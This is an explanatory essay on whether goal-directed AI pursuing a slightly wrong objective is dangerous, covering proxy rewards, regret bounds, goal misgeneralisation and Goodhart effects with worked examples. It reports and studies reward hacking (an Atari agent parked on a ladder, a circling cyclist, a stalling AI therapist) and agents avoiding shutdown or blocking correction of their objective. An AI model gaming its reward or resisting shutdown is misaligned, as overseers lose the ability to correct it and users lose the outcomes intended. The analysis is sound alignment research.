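# Is goal-directed behaviour necessary or sufficient for an agent to be dangerous under a slightly wrong objective?

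## What does the argument from slightly wrong goals say?

An agent is goal-directed if it chooses actions for their results, and would choose differently if another action achieved those results better. A chess program that looks for winning moves is goal-directed, unlike a kettle. One of the basic arguments in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, depends on this property. The argument is that people rarely manage to write down exactly what they want, and a capable machine that pursues what they wrote down may do a lot of damage in the process.

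The argument combines two claims, and someone can accept either one while doubting the other. The first is the mathematical claim that the best way to pursue a slightly wrong goal can turn out very badly when judged by the right goal. The second is that the machine pursues a goal at all.

### The Misspecified Goal argument

The name comes from Rohin Shah (2018), in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*. Shah, an AI safety researcher who later worked at DeepMind, wrote the essay for *Value Learning*, a sequence of forum posts on whether an AI system could learn human values well enough to act on them. He had no canonical text to cite. When a commenter asked for one, he answered that he had looked briefly and found nothing good, but that he kept talking to people who seemed to hold the view. In numbered steps, it runs like this:

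1. The AI system is very intelligent.
2. It makes long-term plans in order to achieve a goal.
3. The goal is slightly misspecified: it differs a little from what people really want.
4. So the system becomes adversarial and works against us.

The argument needs step 1 because a weak agent with a wrong goal does little harm. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) illustrates this with a humanoid robot. If the robot runs on an untrained neural network, it falls over and lies there, but a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal may rearrange the world to score well. The paper also notes that most known cases of reward hacking, in which an agent scores highly by exploiting a loophole in its objective, have been benign.

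Step 2 also depends on the goals being long-term. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, gives the example of a person who cares most about winning the timed chess game in front of them. They have no reason to spend that time gathering resources to invest in playing chess better.

There is a gap between steps 3 and 4. Shah partly fills it in his summary, where he writes that the optimal behaviour for even a slightly misspecified goal "can be very bad according to the true goal". But step 4 requires something closer to "will" than "can", and a very bad outcome does not imply an adversarial agent. To reach that conclusion, Shah also needs the idea of instrumental subgoals, which are things useful for almost any final goal, such as resources or staying switched on. A planner has a reason to stop people from turning it off, because it cannot reach its goal once it is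 off. Shah treats the gathering of power and resources as a consequence of goal-directedness, not as part of its definition, but he thinks the argument depends on it.

Grace's later version makes goal-directedness a separate premise, whereas Shah's only implies it by using the word "goals". Her outline of the basic case starts with the claim that superhuman AI systems are likely to be goal-directed, because such systems are useful and training may produce them by accident. They may also become more goal-directed because, according to coherence arguments, an agent that does not maximise expected utility can be made to lose for certain. She then adds that the outcomes these systems want would probably be "about as bad as an empty universe by human lights", and that the systems could take control of the future from humans. Stating goal-directedness as its own premise makes it easier to dispute,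 as Grace goes on to do.

Shah did not write his essay to refute the argument, and in the comments he said that he agrees with it "conditional on the AI having goals". He was replying to the commenter who had asked for a citation and had also argued that competition could lead to the same problem: some people pursue goals, and artificial agents could pursue them better, so somebody will be tempted to build such agents, and the obvious defence for everyone else is to build their own. If nobody knows by then how to specify the goals correctly, the wrong ones will end up shaping the future. Shah called this a good argument but thought it implied a wider range of solutions than working out how to align a goal-directed AI.

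Shah (2019), in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, suggests alternatives to goal-directed agents. One is a system that interprets requests in ordinary language with common sense, and so would not block a change of instructions. Another is to divide the work among many AI services, each with a bounded task and a short time horizon. He also complains there that writers on AI risk often assume goal-directedness without stating it, which makes the assumption hard to question.

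### Policies, rewards and a dinner

Researchers define "the best way to pursue a goal" precisely using the Markov decision process, a model of acting over time. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions an agent can take, the chances of moving from one state to another under each action, and a reward, which is a number for each state.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) opens with the example of Alice, whose AI assistant learns her tastes from her choices. When offered ice cream or vegetables, Alice chooses the vegetables. She may enjoy them more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health, in which case a good assistant would look for a healthier kind of ice cream.

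Suppose the assistant now runs Alice's kitchen. The state is what is in the fridge and how Alice has been eating lately. The actions are the things the assistant can order or cook, and their outcomes are partly random because deliveries sometimes fail. A policy specifies what the assistant does in each state, or the probability of each action. The true reward scores states by what Alice wants. The proxy reward is the imperfect substitute that the assistant actually uses.

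Marklund and his co-authors score a policy by its long-run average reward: add up the reward over T steps, take the expected value, divide by T, and let T grow without limit. (Other work uses a discounted sum, in which each further step into the future counts for a little less.) An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats on this score. Regret is the true reward lost by following some other policy:

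regret of a policy = average true reward of the truly optimal policy − average true reward of this policy

Suppose, with invented numbers, that serving vegetables every night averages 6 by Alice's true reward and serving the healthy ice cream averages 9. The assistant has misread her choice, so its proxy reward averages 9 for vegetables and 5 for the healthy ice cream. If those are the only two policies, serving vegetables every night is optimal for the proxy, and its regret by Alice's true reward is 9 − 6 = 3.

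None of this requires the assistant to be goal-directed. A policy is only a rule, and the rule "vegetables every night" could be written on a card. If the shop ran out of vegetables, a goal-directed assistant would find another shop, but one that only followed the card would not. So a theorem about optimal policies covers the first of the two claims. It applies to a real system only to the extent that the system keeps finding near-optimal behaviour as circumstances change.

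A system can also learn a wrong goal even when the reward is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know beforehand. In training, it shared the environment with an expert bot that visited them in the right order, and it learned to follow the bot. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed that bot too. It still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it received repeated penalties and kept following the bot, although it could observe its own reward. Doing nothing or moving at random would usually have earned a reward of 0 or 1.

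The reward had been correct throughout. The agent had learned a goal that matched the intended one in training but differed from it afterwards, which is called goal misgeneralisation. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. They do not count that as goal misgeneralisation, because the agent had lost its competence too. Their definition requires only that the system's behaviour fit some goal other than the intended one while the system keeps the abilities needed for the intended goal. The system does not have to represent a goal internally.

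The two problems call for different repairs. Correcting the proxy would help Alice's assistant, but the spheres agent's reward had no error to correct. In another experiment by the same researchers, agents collected apples and could pick up shields against monsters. Agents trained only on short episodes, when monsters were nearly always present, kept gathering shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on longer episodes did not. More varied training thus fixed a problem that a better reward could not have fixed. The Misspecified Goal argument applies to both kinds of problem, since step 3 only requires that the goal the system pursues be wrong.

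### Three ways to be slightly wrong

"Slightly" is the vaguest word in the argument, and people on opposite sides of it often have different errors in mind.

The error may be small everywhere, so that the assistant's score for each state is within, say, a tenth of a point of Alice's. Grace has this case in mind when she asks what a catastrophic small difference would look like. One possibility she raises is an AI that values satisfaction slightly more relative to joy than it should. Humans presumably differ from each other by at least that much, and she argues that the real question is how close is close enough, which nobody knows.

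The proxy may also be right almost everywhere but badly wrong in a few situations. Suppose it scores a million dishes correctly but gives the highest score to one that Alice is allergic to. The average error is tiny, but a system that looks for the highest score will choose that dish. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) states that maximising the proxy can lead to reward hacking if the proxy ranks a single bad output above the truly best one.

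Such errors are hard to notice because designers check a proxy against ordinary behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a reasonable proxy as one that correlates with the true reward under some existing base policy. For instance, average traffic speed correlates with shorter commutes when people drive as they usually do, but that correlation may not hold for driving that nobody has tried. Goal misgeneralisation is similar in that the learned goal matches the intended one across the training situations but diverges widely outside them.

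The third possibility is that the proxy leaves out something people value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, open with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and forgot about food. They then describe a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four. The model caps the sum of their squares to represent users' finite attention and limited screen space, so increasing one eventually means reducing another. Revenue is easy to measure but well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. As the system optimises the proxy, true utility first rises, then levels off and falls. In their general model, if the process settles, every omitted attribute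 ends up at its lowest possible value. They add that this alone does not make the final state bad.

Leaving out one component of human value is a slight error only in the sense that it takes few words to describe. Grace makes this point against the old thesis that human value is fragile, which its defenders support by removing one component, such as boredom, and imagining the endless repetition that follows. She replies that you could call faces fragile on the same grounds, since a face without a nose hardly looks like a face. A child drawing from memory might leave out the nose, but image generators trained on many photographs almost never do, and she expects goals learned from data to resemble the photographs more than the drawing. She admits that rare, large errors happen, having once seen a generated face made of neon green goo, but she guesses that developers could make them very uncommon.

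### Dangerous or merely disappointing

Alice can be better off with her assistant even though it has a regret of 3 and optimally pursues the wrong goal. Suppose that before she had it, she was often too tired to cook and her evenings averaged 5. With the assistant, she gets 6.

Regret measures the distance from the best possible outcome, so it doesn't show whether an agent leaves its designer worse off than having no agent. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object to much of the existing theory for this reason. They propose comparing performance with a baseline value, which is what the designer would get if nobody deployed the agent. Performance below the baseline is detrimental but not necessarily catastrophic. Their example is a robot that knocks over a vase. A definition of catastrophe therefore also needs some measure of how bad the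 performance is. *Correlated Proxies* instead compares performance with what the base policy achieves. Under its definition, a traffic-control policy counts as reward hacking if it earns less true reward than typical human driving.

The worst imaginable outcome is also a poor benchmark, because a malicious agent would aim for it and malice is not the worry. Marklund and colleagues compare the case to people cutting down a rainforest, where the animals suffer although nobody set out to hurt them. "Adversarial" in step 4 is likewise best read as a conflict over what happens, not as hostility. A dangerous agent is therefore one liable to leave people far worse off than they would have been without it, not one that only falls short of the optimum.

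### Necessary and sufficient

Goal-directedness is sufficient for danger if every very capable agent that pursues a slightly wrong goal is dangerous, so one harmless agent of that kind would refute the claim. It is necessary if every dangerous agent is goal-directed, which a dangerous agent that pursues nothing would refute. The two are independent, so there are four combinations to consider, here with a candidate for each.

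| | Dangerous | Not dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | a very capable planner with a slightly wrong long-term goal | a player who wants only to win the present game of chess |
| Not goal-directed | a powerful system of fixed responses that does great harm without aiming at anything | the untrained robot that falls over |

The table's placement of the candidates is open to dispute. The chess player has a short-term goal, so a defender of the Misspecified Goal argument can fairly reply that step 2 already excludes it. The rows are also not clean categories. Grace describes a spectrum that runs from a thermostat, through one that also works the windows, to a system that builds a mining empire to keep your room at 68 degrees. Danger may begin at some level of goal-directedness along that spectrum. Either claim could also have exceptions and still hold in most cases, which is probably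 what matters to someone deciding what to build.

The systems in the lower row pursue no goal, but they can still have a slightly wrong objective, in the sense that developers trained them on it or selected them for scoring well on it. A flaw in that objective can show up in their behaviour even though they don't pursue it.

Shah's argument is only that goal-directed behaviour is sufficient for danger, given its other premises. But questioning the argument leads him to hope that people might get the benefits of powerful AI from systems without long-term goals, and that hope depends on something like goal-directed behaviour being necessary for danger. If systems that pursue no goal are about as dangerous as those that do, replacing one with the other gains little.

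## How can the best policy for a slightly wrong goal be very bad?

In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund and colleagues describe a world with only three states in which the best policy for a slightly wrong goal is the worst policy for the right one. The paper studies the error of mistaking a means for an end. In its opening example, Alice eats vegetables to stay healthy, but her assistant may treat eating them as an end in itself.

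### The robot that stays on the slope

A robot that climbs a mountain for its designer can illustrate the paper's abstract states. Each day the robot either moves or stays.

| State | Name in the paper | True reward per day | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base camp | common state | 0 | If the robot moves, the weather lets it reach the slope with probability e; otherwise it remains in camp |
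| Slope | instrumental goal (the means) | −1 | If it moves, it reaches the summit; if it stays, it remains on the slope |
| Summit | terminal goal (the end) | M | It returns to camp, whatever it does |

Let M = 20 and e = 0.01. A robot that always moves waits in camp for 100 days on average, then spends one day on the slope and one on the summit. A full round takes 102 days and earns 0 − 1 + 20 = 19, or about 0.19 a day. In general, the average is e(M − 1)/(1 + 2e). No policy does better. A robot that never leaves camp averages 0. A robot that walks to the slope and stays there averages −1, the worst possible average, because no state has a lower reward.

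Suppose the proxy is correct about the camp and the summit but scores the slope at +1 instead of −1. Under this proxy, a robot that keeps climbing earns 0 + 1 + 20 = 21 per round, or 21/102 ≈ 0.21 a day, while one that stays on the slope earns 1 a day. Staying earns more because the climbing robot reaches the summit only once every 102 days, even though the proxy scores the summit twenty times as high as the slope. The best policy for the proxy is therefore to stay on the slope forever, which gives a true average of −1 a day and a regret of 0.19 − (−1) = 1.19.

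An error of 2 is only about a tenth of the gap in reward between the worst and best states, but it is large compared with the averages a policy can actually reach, which run from −1 to 0.19. The error wipes out everything the robot could have gained and leaves the designer worse off than with a robot that never left camp. Marklund and colleagues call this severe misalignment. The loss in average reward can never exceed twice the largest error at any state, so the example does not turn a tiny error into an enormous loss. It is also not a catastrophe by their later definition, which requires more than falling below what the designer would have had anyway.

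### Why the best policy jumps

As the error grows, the robot switches abruptly from the summit to the slope. The table below varies only the proxy's score for the slope.

| Proxy score for the slope | Proxy average if it keeps climbing | Proxy average if it stays on the slope | True average of the policy the proxy favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (correct) | 0.186 | −1 | 0.186 |
| 0 | 0.196 | 0 | 0.186 |
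| 0.19 | 0.198 | 0.19 | 0.186 |
| 0.20 | 0.198 | 0.20 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.206 | 1 | −1 |

If x is the score for the slope, the robot stays on the slope once x is greater than (x + 20)/102, which means x > 20/101, or about 0.198. The error causes no loss until x passes that threshold, when the robot loses everything. Increasing the error beyond that point makes no further difference.

We can see why geometrically if we describe each policy by the share of days the robot spends in camp, on the slope and on the summit. The three shares add up to 1, so every policy is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for "always in camp", "always on the slope" and "always on the summit". The robot can't reach most of that triangle, because it can't spend more than 1 day in 102 on the summit under any policy. The points it can reach form a much flatter triangle along the side between the camp and slope corners,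 and each corner of this flatter triangle is a simple policy: stay in camp, stay on the slope, or keep climbing.

A policy's average reward is the sum of each state's reward multiplied by the share of days spent there. This is a linear function of the shares, so its highest value on the reachable triangle is at a corner, or along a whole edge if two corners tie. A compromise between climbing and staying is therefore never strictly the best. If the reward is drawn as an arrow, the best policy is the reachable point furthest in the arrow's direction. The true reward points almost straight up, towards the summit. The triangle is so flat that its upper edge is nearly level, so tilting the arrow slightly towards the slope moves the furthest point from one end of that edge to the other.

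*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) works out the same geometry for any Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions. The paper describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The possible counts form a solid with flat faces, and there is always an optimal policy at one of its corners. Once the proxy points far enough away from the true reward, the optimum jumps to another corner.

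They also measured how often optimising a proxy lowers the true reward. They generated grid worlds, random worlds and branching trees, drew a true reward for each at random, and made proxies by blending it step by step with a second random reward. They then trained policies on the proxies under increasing optimisation pressure, from policies that acted largely at random towards ones that took only the highest-scoring actions. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose at first and later fell. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. That figure includes any fall, however small, and many of the proxies were more than slightly wrong. The effect was therefore common in these randomly generated worlds, but most of the wrong proxies did not produce it.

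### What kind of world this takes

The same error would do no harm on an easier mountain. If the weather were always good (e = 1), a round would take three days and earn 21 points by the proxy. That is 7 a day, compared with 1 a day for staying on the slope, so the robot would keep climbing, and its true average would be 19/3, or about 6.3 a day. The error also wouldn't matter if the robot couldn't stop on the slope, because it could then collect the extra points only on its way to the summit.

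Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make a world sensitive to this mistake. First, some states offer a high reward, but the agent can't visit them often. Second, some states have high value and the agent can visit them often, but their own reward is well below average. A state's "value" here means the reward that an optimal policy can expect from that state onwards, measured against the policy's long-run average. The slope has a reward of −1, but its value is 18.6 above the camp's. This is because a robot on the slope has already been through a wait that averages 100 days, and each day of waiting means missing the long-run average reward of 0.186. The summit's value is 19.8 above the camp's, so the slope is almost as valuable as the summit.

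This gives the authors an exact definition of confusing means with ends. Up to a change of scale and a constant, the proxy is a mixture:

proxy = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value

The degree of conflation, β, is greater than 0 and at most 1. With M = 20 and e = 0.01, a β of about 0.10 gives the slope a score of roughly +1. The robot stays on the slope once β exceeds 0.061. With M = 1,000 and e = 0.001, a β of 0.003 is enough.

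Their first theorem generalises this pattern. For any minimum degree of conflation, however small, the best policy for the proxy has a true average of −1 whenever M is large enough and e is small enough. The world is chosen after the error, so the theorem does not show that every slight conflation is ruinous in a given world. On the original mountain, a β of 0.05 causes no loss. The theorem also covers only this family of three-state worlds. Marklund and colleagues leave a general version for future work, and they expect their definition to be too strict for real settings, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value.

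Their examples from outside the model are therefore informal. One is a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Therapists often treat the disorder by asking patients to resist a compulsion, such as handwashing, for a minute at first and later for longer. Once a patient is cured, they leave, and the AI therapist receives no more reward. If its reward function gives credit for short abstentions, the best policy may be to keep asking for one more minute and never build up to a cure. The provider would presumably notice and fix this, but they point out that the fix might just move the problem to another subgoal.

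Marklund and colleagues give another example, in which an agent avoids shutting down. The usual argument is that an agent stays on because doing so helps it achieve its other goals, but they describe a different reason. Suppose the designer wants the agent to shut down, and the proxy gives some credit for steps towards shutdown. The agent can then earn that credit indefinitely by always being about to shut down and never doing it. As in the example of the robot on the slope, this happens because the reward for the means lasts longer than the reward for the end.

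### How a learner comes to value the means

Programmers sometimes score the slope at +1 on purpose, because an agent that earns points for progress learns faster than one that earns them only at the summit. Marklund and colleagues include a simulated cyclist from 1998 in their collection of recorded accidents. Its designers rewarded it for getting closer to a goal, and it learned to circle the goal at varying distances. Some ways of adding rewards for progress leave the ranking of policies unchanged, and Marklund and colleagues credit the classic one to Ng, Harada and Russell (1999).

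But the error can also creep in when nobody writes a reward for the means, because many systems learn their rewards from people's choices. In a common method, a person watches two short clips of behaviour and picks the better one. The learner assumes that the choice depends on the reward within the clips:

probability of choosing clip 1 = σ(total reward in clip 1 − total reward in clip 2)

The logistic function σ turns the difference between the totals into a probability, which is one half when the totals are equal and approaches 1 as clip 1's total rises further above the other's. The learner then looks for the reward function under which the recorded choices are most probable.

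People don't choose between clips that way. Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) give the example of a robot on a grid with treasure in one corner. If the robot doesn't reach the treasure in either clip, both clips contain zero reward, and by the formula the viewer should be indifferent. But a real viewer would pick the clip in which the robot heads for the treasure. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, proposed a more realistic model in which people judge a clip by the reward it contains plus the value of the state where it ends.

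Suppose people choose in this way but the learner still uses the simpler formula. Someone compares two one-step clips that both start in camp, one ending in camp and the other on the slope. The starting state contributes the same reward to both clips, so the choice depends only on the difference in value between the end states, which is 18.6 in favour of the slope. The learner's formula includes only reward, so the learner concludes that the slope's reward is 18.6 points higher than the camp's. Marklund and colleagues prove more generally that if such comparisons link all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant, which is complete conflation (β = 1). More choices would not help, because the proof already assumes an unlimited number of them.

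With a reward learned this way, the robot can go wrong even if the end isn't especially valuable. At e = 0.01, it stays on the slope for any M above about 1.01. Longer clips contain more actual reward, so they produce a blend of reward and value instead of pure value, but severe misalignment is expected there too.

One possible fix is to give the learner the better model of choice and have it estimate reward and value separately. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* shows that under that model an agent can still infer a person's goals, whatever the person believes about the future. Marklund and colleagues suspect that separating reward and value perfectly may be too difficult, and note that in their example even a slight mixture can be disastrous. Their worry seems right for worlds with rare and very valuable ends. On the original mountain, though, any mixture below 6% would be good enough.

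### A ladder in an old video game

The closest experimental parallel to the slope is in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018). They trained agents on nine Atari games without showing them the score. The agents learned from an expert's demonstrations and from a reward model, a network trained on choices between clips less than two seconds long. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder to get a key. One agent climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there, collecting reward from the model while its game score collapsed.

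Marklund and colleagues read this as conflation, since the model's reward is high when the agent moves up the ladder. The ladder also has both of the properties they describe, because the agent can stand at the top indefinitely, whereas finishing the level ends the game. In another game, Private Eye, an agent shuffled left and right under a window where a suspect was hiding. It sometimes jumped and missed, and they treat the apparent reward for nearly catching him as a separate problem. They add that none of this is catastrophic.

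The ladder is weaker evidence for their account of human choice than it looks. In most of these experiments, a program chose between clips by comparing the game's true score, and the reward model in the ladder case appears to have come from such a run. The program didn't anticipate later events, so it had no reason to prefer the ladder for what lay beyond it. Ibarz and colleagues instead suggest that the learned reward matched the true one only roughly over short intervals, and that an agent can exploit a reward the model gives slightly too early or too late. The example of the robot on the slope doesn't depend on where the error came from, so the ladder case still illustrates what happens once a means to a goal is rewarded in itself.

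The paper's results with human annotators are better evidence. The annotators tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. The resulting rewards created what the paper calls "reward pits", which trapped agents in repetitive and fruitless behaviour instead of encouraging exploration.

Ibarz and colleagues found that exploitation persisted only when they froze the reward model and trained a new agent against it. When they kept collecting the annotator's choices during training, the annotator could mark the useless behaviour as bad soon after it appeared, which closed the loophole. The robot on the slope resembles the frozen case, because nobody corrects its proxy.

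### A valued thing left out

A proxy can also go wrong while scoring everything it mentions correctly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, whose recommender system counted advertising revenue and ignored community well-being, prove a general theorem about this. In their model, the state of the world is a list of L attributes that people value, and each attribute has a lowest possible level. They make these assumptions:

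- True utility is continuous and rises with every attribute.
- Resources are limited, and every attribute uses some, so past a certain point more of one means less of another.
- The proxy is continuous and rises with each attribute it mentions, but it leaves out at least one.
- The robot can move only through feasible states, and it eventually pushes the proxy as high as it will go.

The theorem also gives a condition under which running an omitted attribute down to its lowest level is bad. The condition is that, for every utility level u, the set of feasible states worth at least u is compact. This roughly means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Under this condition, for any incomplete proxy and any u, however low, the robot ends up with a true utility of u or less, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. Conversely,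 if the condition fails, the robot can push some incomplete proxy to its limit while true utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

The proof starts from the acceptable state with the highest proxy score. Removing a little of an omitted attribute and using the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy raises the score. The reachable state with the highest score is therefore outside the acceptable set, so a robot that keeps raising its score must eventually leave that set, whichever method of optimisation it uses.

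Suppose, for example, that Alice's assistant divides a budget between taste, a, and nutrition, b, so that a + b = 1. Her true utility is ln a + ln b, so each extra bit of taste or nutrition matters less the more she has of it, and having almost none of either is terrible. The proxy is ln a, which leaves out nutrition.

| a | b | Proxy: ln a | True utility: ln a + ln b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.69 | −1.39 |
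| 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.11 | −2.41 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.01 | −4.62 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | −0.001 | −6.91 |

The even split is the true optimum. As the assistant moves money towards taste, the proxy creeps up towards 0 while true utility falls without limit. The last gains are by far the most expensive. Going from 0.99 to 0.999 adds less than 0.01 to the proxy and takes 2.29 off true utility. An assistant that stopped at 0.9 would already have most of the proxy's gain and would have done much less damage, so a great deal depends on how hard it optimises. (The theorem allows attributes to fall without limit, whereas a and b can't go below zero. If you take ln a and ln b as the attributes instead, the example meets its conditions exactly.)

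The harm here comes from diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the compactness condition holds if, for every attribute, the utility added per unit of resources never increases as the attribute grows and eventually shrinks to zero, given some technical assumptions about how the attributes combine. Without diminishing returns, the harm can disappear. If Alice's true utility were a + b, the assistant could spend the whole budget on taste and she would lose nothing, because the total would still be 1. So leaving something out of the objective is harmful when people need some of everything and the omitted thing can become very scarce. Much of what people care about, including food and sleep, seems to be like that, but the theorem doesn't show that it is.

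The theorem also assumes that the proxy never changes and that the robot is free to reduce the attributes the proxy omits. If the robot must leave those attributes unchanged, optimizing a suitable proxy produces only real gains, though it is hard to protect many attributes that nobody has listed. Alternatively, people can keep updating the proxy so that it always covers what matters most at the moment. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this brings steady improvement for a while if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up. This fits the Atari results, where continued feedback closed the loopholes. But the robot must also let people change its proxy, and a planner with a long-term goal may have a reason to prevent that.

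### Drawn to the disagreement

On the mountain, the loss comes all at once and stops at −1, while in the budget example it grows gradually and without limit. The agent still heads for the same kind of place in both.

While the robot keeps climbing, it spends one day in 102 on the slope. A designer who checked the proxy against those expeditions would find an average proxy reward of 0.21 and an average true reward of 0.19, and would probably be satisfied. Once the robot maximises the proxy, it spends every day on the slope, and the gap between the two averages grows from 0.02 to 2. The robot stops there only because of the error in the proxy, since the true reward gives it no reason to stay.

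In the budget example, the proxy differs from the true objective only by leaving out ln b. At the even split, which is best for Alice, moving a small amount from nutrition to taste makes almost no difference to her, because the gain in taste roughly offsets the loss in nutrition. The proxy counts only the gain, so the assistant's entire incentive to leave that split comes from the missing term, which matters more with each further step. In both examples, the disagreement between the proxy and the true objective causes the agent to go where they disagree.

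## When does a small error in the goal cost only a little?

If the proxy and the true reward never differ by more than d in any state, the best policy for the proxy gets an average true reward at most 2d below the best possible. This holds in every finite Markov decision process, even if the agent seeks out states where the two rewards disagree, so it limits the first of the two claims in the Misspecified Goal argument.

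### The 2d bound

A policy's average reward weights each state by how often the agent visits it, so if the proxy and the true reward differ by at most d in every state, any given policy's proxy average and true average also differ by at most d. Let P be the best policy for the proxy and T the truly best policy. The proof takes three lines:

1. true average of P ≥ proxy average of P − d
2. proxy average of P ≥ proxy average of T, because P is optimal for the proxy
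3. proxy average of T ≥ true average of T − d

Together they give: true average of P ≥ true average of T − 2d.

If reward is discounted by a factor g at each step, the weights 1, g, g², … add up to 1/(1 − g) instead of 1. Each d in the proof becomes d/(1 − g), so the loss in total reward is at most 2d/(1 − g).

Suppose Alice's assistant scores every possible evening to within 0.1 of her true reward, on a scale from 0 to 10. She then loses at most 0.2 an evening through its mistakes. With g = 0.99, she loses at most 20 in total, when a perfect life of dinners would be worth 1,000. The loss can reach 20. If one dinner is worth 5.1 to Alice and another 4.9, and the assistant scores both at 5, it has no reason to choose the better one and may serve her the worse one every evening.

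In the three-state example of Marklund and colleagues, where the robot stays on the slope, d is 2, so the bound allows a loss of 4. The actual loss was about 1.19. Adding a constant to every proxy score doesn't change the ranking of policies, so we can tighten the bound by subtracting 1 from every score. The errors become −1, +1 and −1, which makes d 1 and the bound 2. This still guarantees nothing, because the best and worst attainable averages are only 1.19 apart. The bound rules out the slope only if d is below about 0.59. That is nearly exact here, because the robot switches to the slope once the shifted error reaches 0.60.

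The proof also shows that the loss is at most the amount by which the proxy underrates T plus the amount by which it overrates P. Errors about any other policy do not add to the loss.

### Accurate on average

Developers rarely know d. They fit a learned reward to data and check its average error on the same kind of data, but the bound depends on the largest error in any state the agent can reach.

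An average error limits the largest error if the data cover every state. If each state makes up at least a share p of the data, an average error of a means the error in any state is at most a/p, so the loss is at most 2a/p. On the mountain, data from a climbing robot include the slope on one day in 102, so an average error of 0.02 allows an error of 2 there. If a dish turns up once in a million dinners, an average error of 0.001 allows an error of 1,000 on that dish, which is no limit on a ten-point scale. The average error also sets no limit for a state that never appears in the data.

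Karwowski and colleagues point out that optimising against a learned reward in effect shifts the distribution of situations away from the one used to fit the reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) had warned that a learned reward over many dimensions may be vulnerable if it has "pathologically high values along at least one dimension". "Every state" also includes states the designer doesn't know exist. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes two overlapping kinds of reward hacking. In the first, the reward itself is flawed. In the second, the reward may be reasonable, but the agent finds a glitch or omission in the environment. Checking the reward in every intended situation therefore doesn't cover the situations an agent reaches through a glitch.

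Marklund and colleagues report that Fluri and colleagues (2025), in their theory of the perils of optimising learned rewards, measure performance by normalised regret. This is regret divided by the gap between the best and worst attainable values, so 0 is perfect and 1 is as bad as possible. The robot on the slope scores 1 although its proxy was off by only 0.02 on average in the climbing data, so a low average error can accompany the worst possible regret.

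### Why things get better before they get worse

An agent in training moves gradually towards the best policy for its proxy. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives a small example that shows the whole path. The example uses reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a language model to score highly on a reward model learned from people's choices. They also penalise the language model for moving far from its original behaviour. They usually measure that distance by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

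In the example, the model can give three answers to a prompt. The proxy is weighted 60% on true acceptability and 40% on an irrelevant feature that people happened to reward.

| Answer | Share before training | True acceptability | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Before training, the proxy correlates well with acceptability across the model's answers (about 0.88), but it gives the highest score to C, the worst answer. Training multiplies each answer's share by exp(proxy score/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the shares to add up to 1. A smaller λ means more optimisation pressure. Gans works out the first and last rows, and the rows in between follow from his formula.

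| Penalty λ | Share of answer C | Average true acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| no training | 2% | 0.743 |
| 1 | 2% | 0.753 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.824 |
| 0.035 | 7% | 0.862 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.555 |
| towards 0 | 100% | 0.4 |

At first the model mostly replaces B with A, which is a real improvement. Once B is gone, the model can raise the score only by replacing A with C. The largest error in the proxy is 0.28, so the bound allows a loss of up to 0.56. The final loss, compared with always answering A, is 0.5. The designer would like to stop near λ = 0.035 but can't see the values in the right-hand column.

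Karwowski and colleagues explain the same pattern by treating the possible policies as a flat-faced solid and each reward as an arrow in it. Training moves the policy in roughly the direction that raises the proxy reward fastest. While the policy is inside the solid, it can move straight along the proxy's arrow, and if that arrow is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's arrow, the true reward rises too. When the policy reaches a face, it has to turn and move along that face, which may lower the true reward. With each further turn, the proxy reward rises less per unit of distance and the true reward becomes more likely to fall.

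This suggests a rule for when to stop training. Suppose the designer knows that the true reward's arrow is at most θ degrees from the proxy's, and let φ be the angle between the current direction of movement and the proxy's arrow. The true reward's arrow is then at most φ + θ from the direction of movement, so the true reward can't fall while φ + θ is 90 degrees or less, or equivalently while cos φ ≥ sin θ. The designer can check this without knowing the true reward, because the proxy's gain per unit of distance is the length of its arrow times cos φ. Training should stop once that gain drops below the arrow's length times sin θ.

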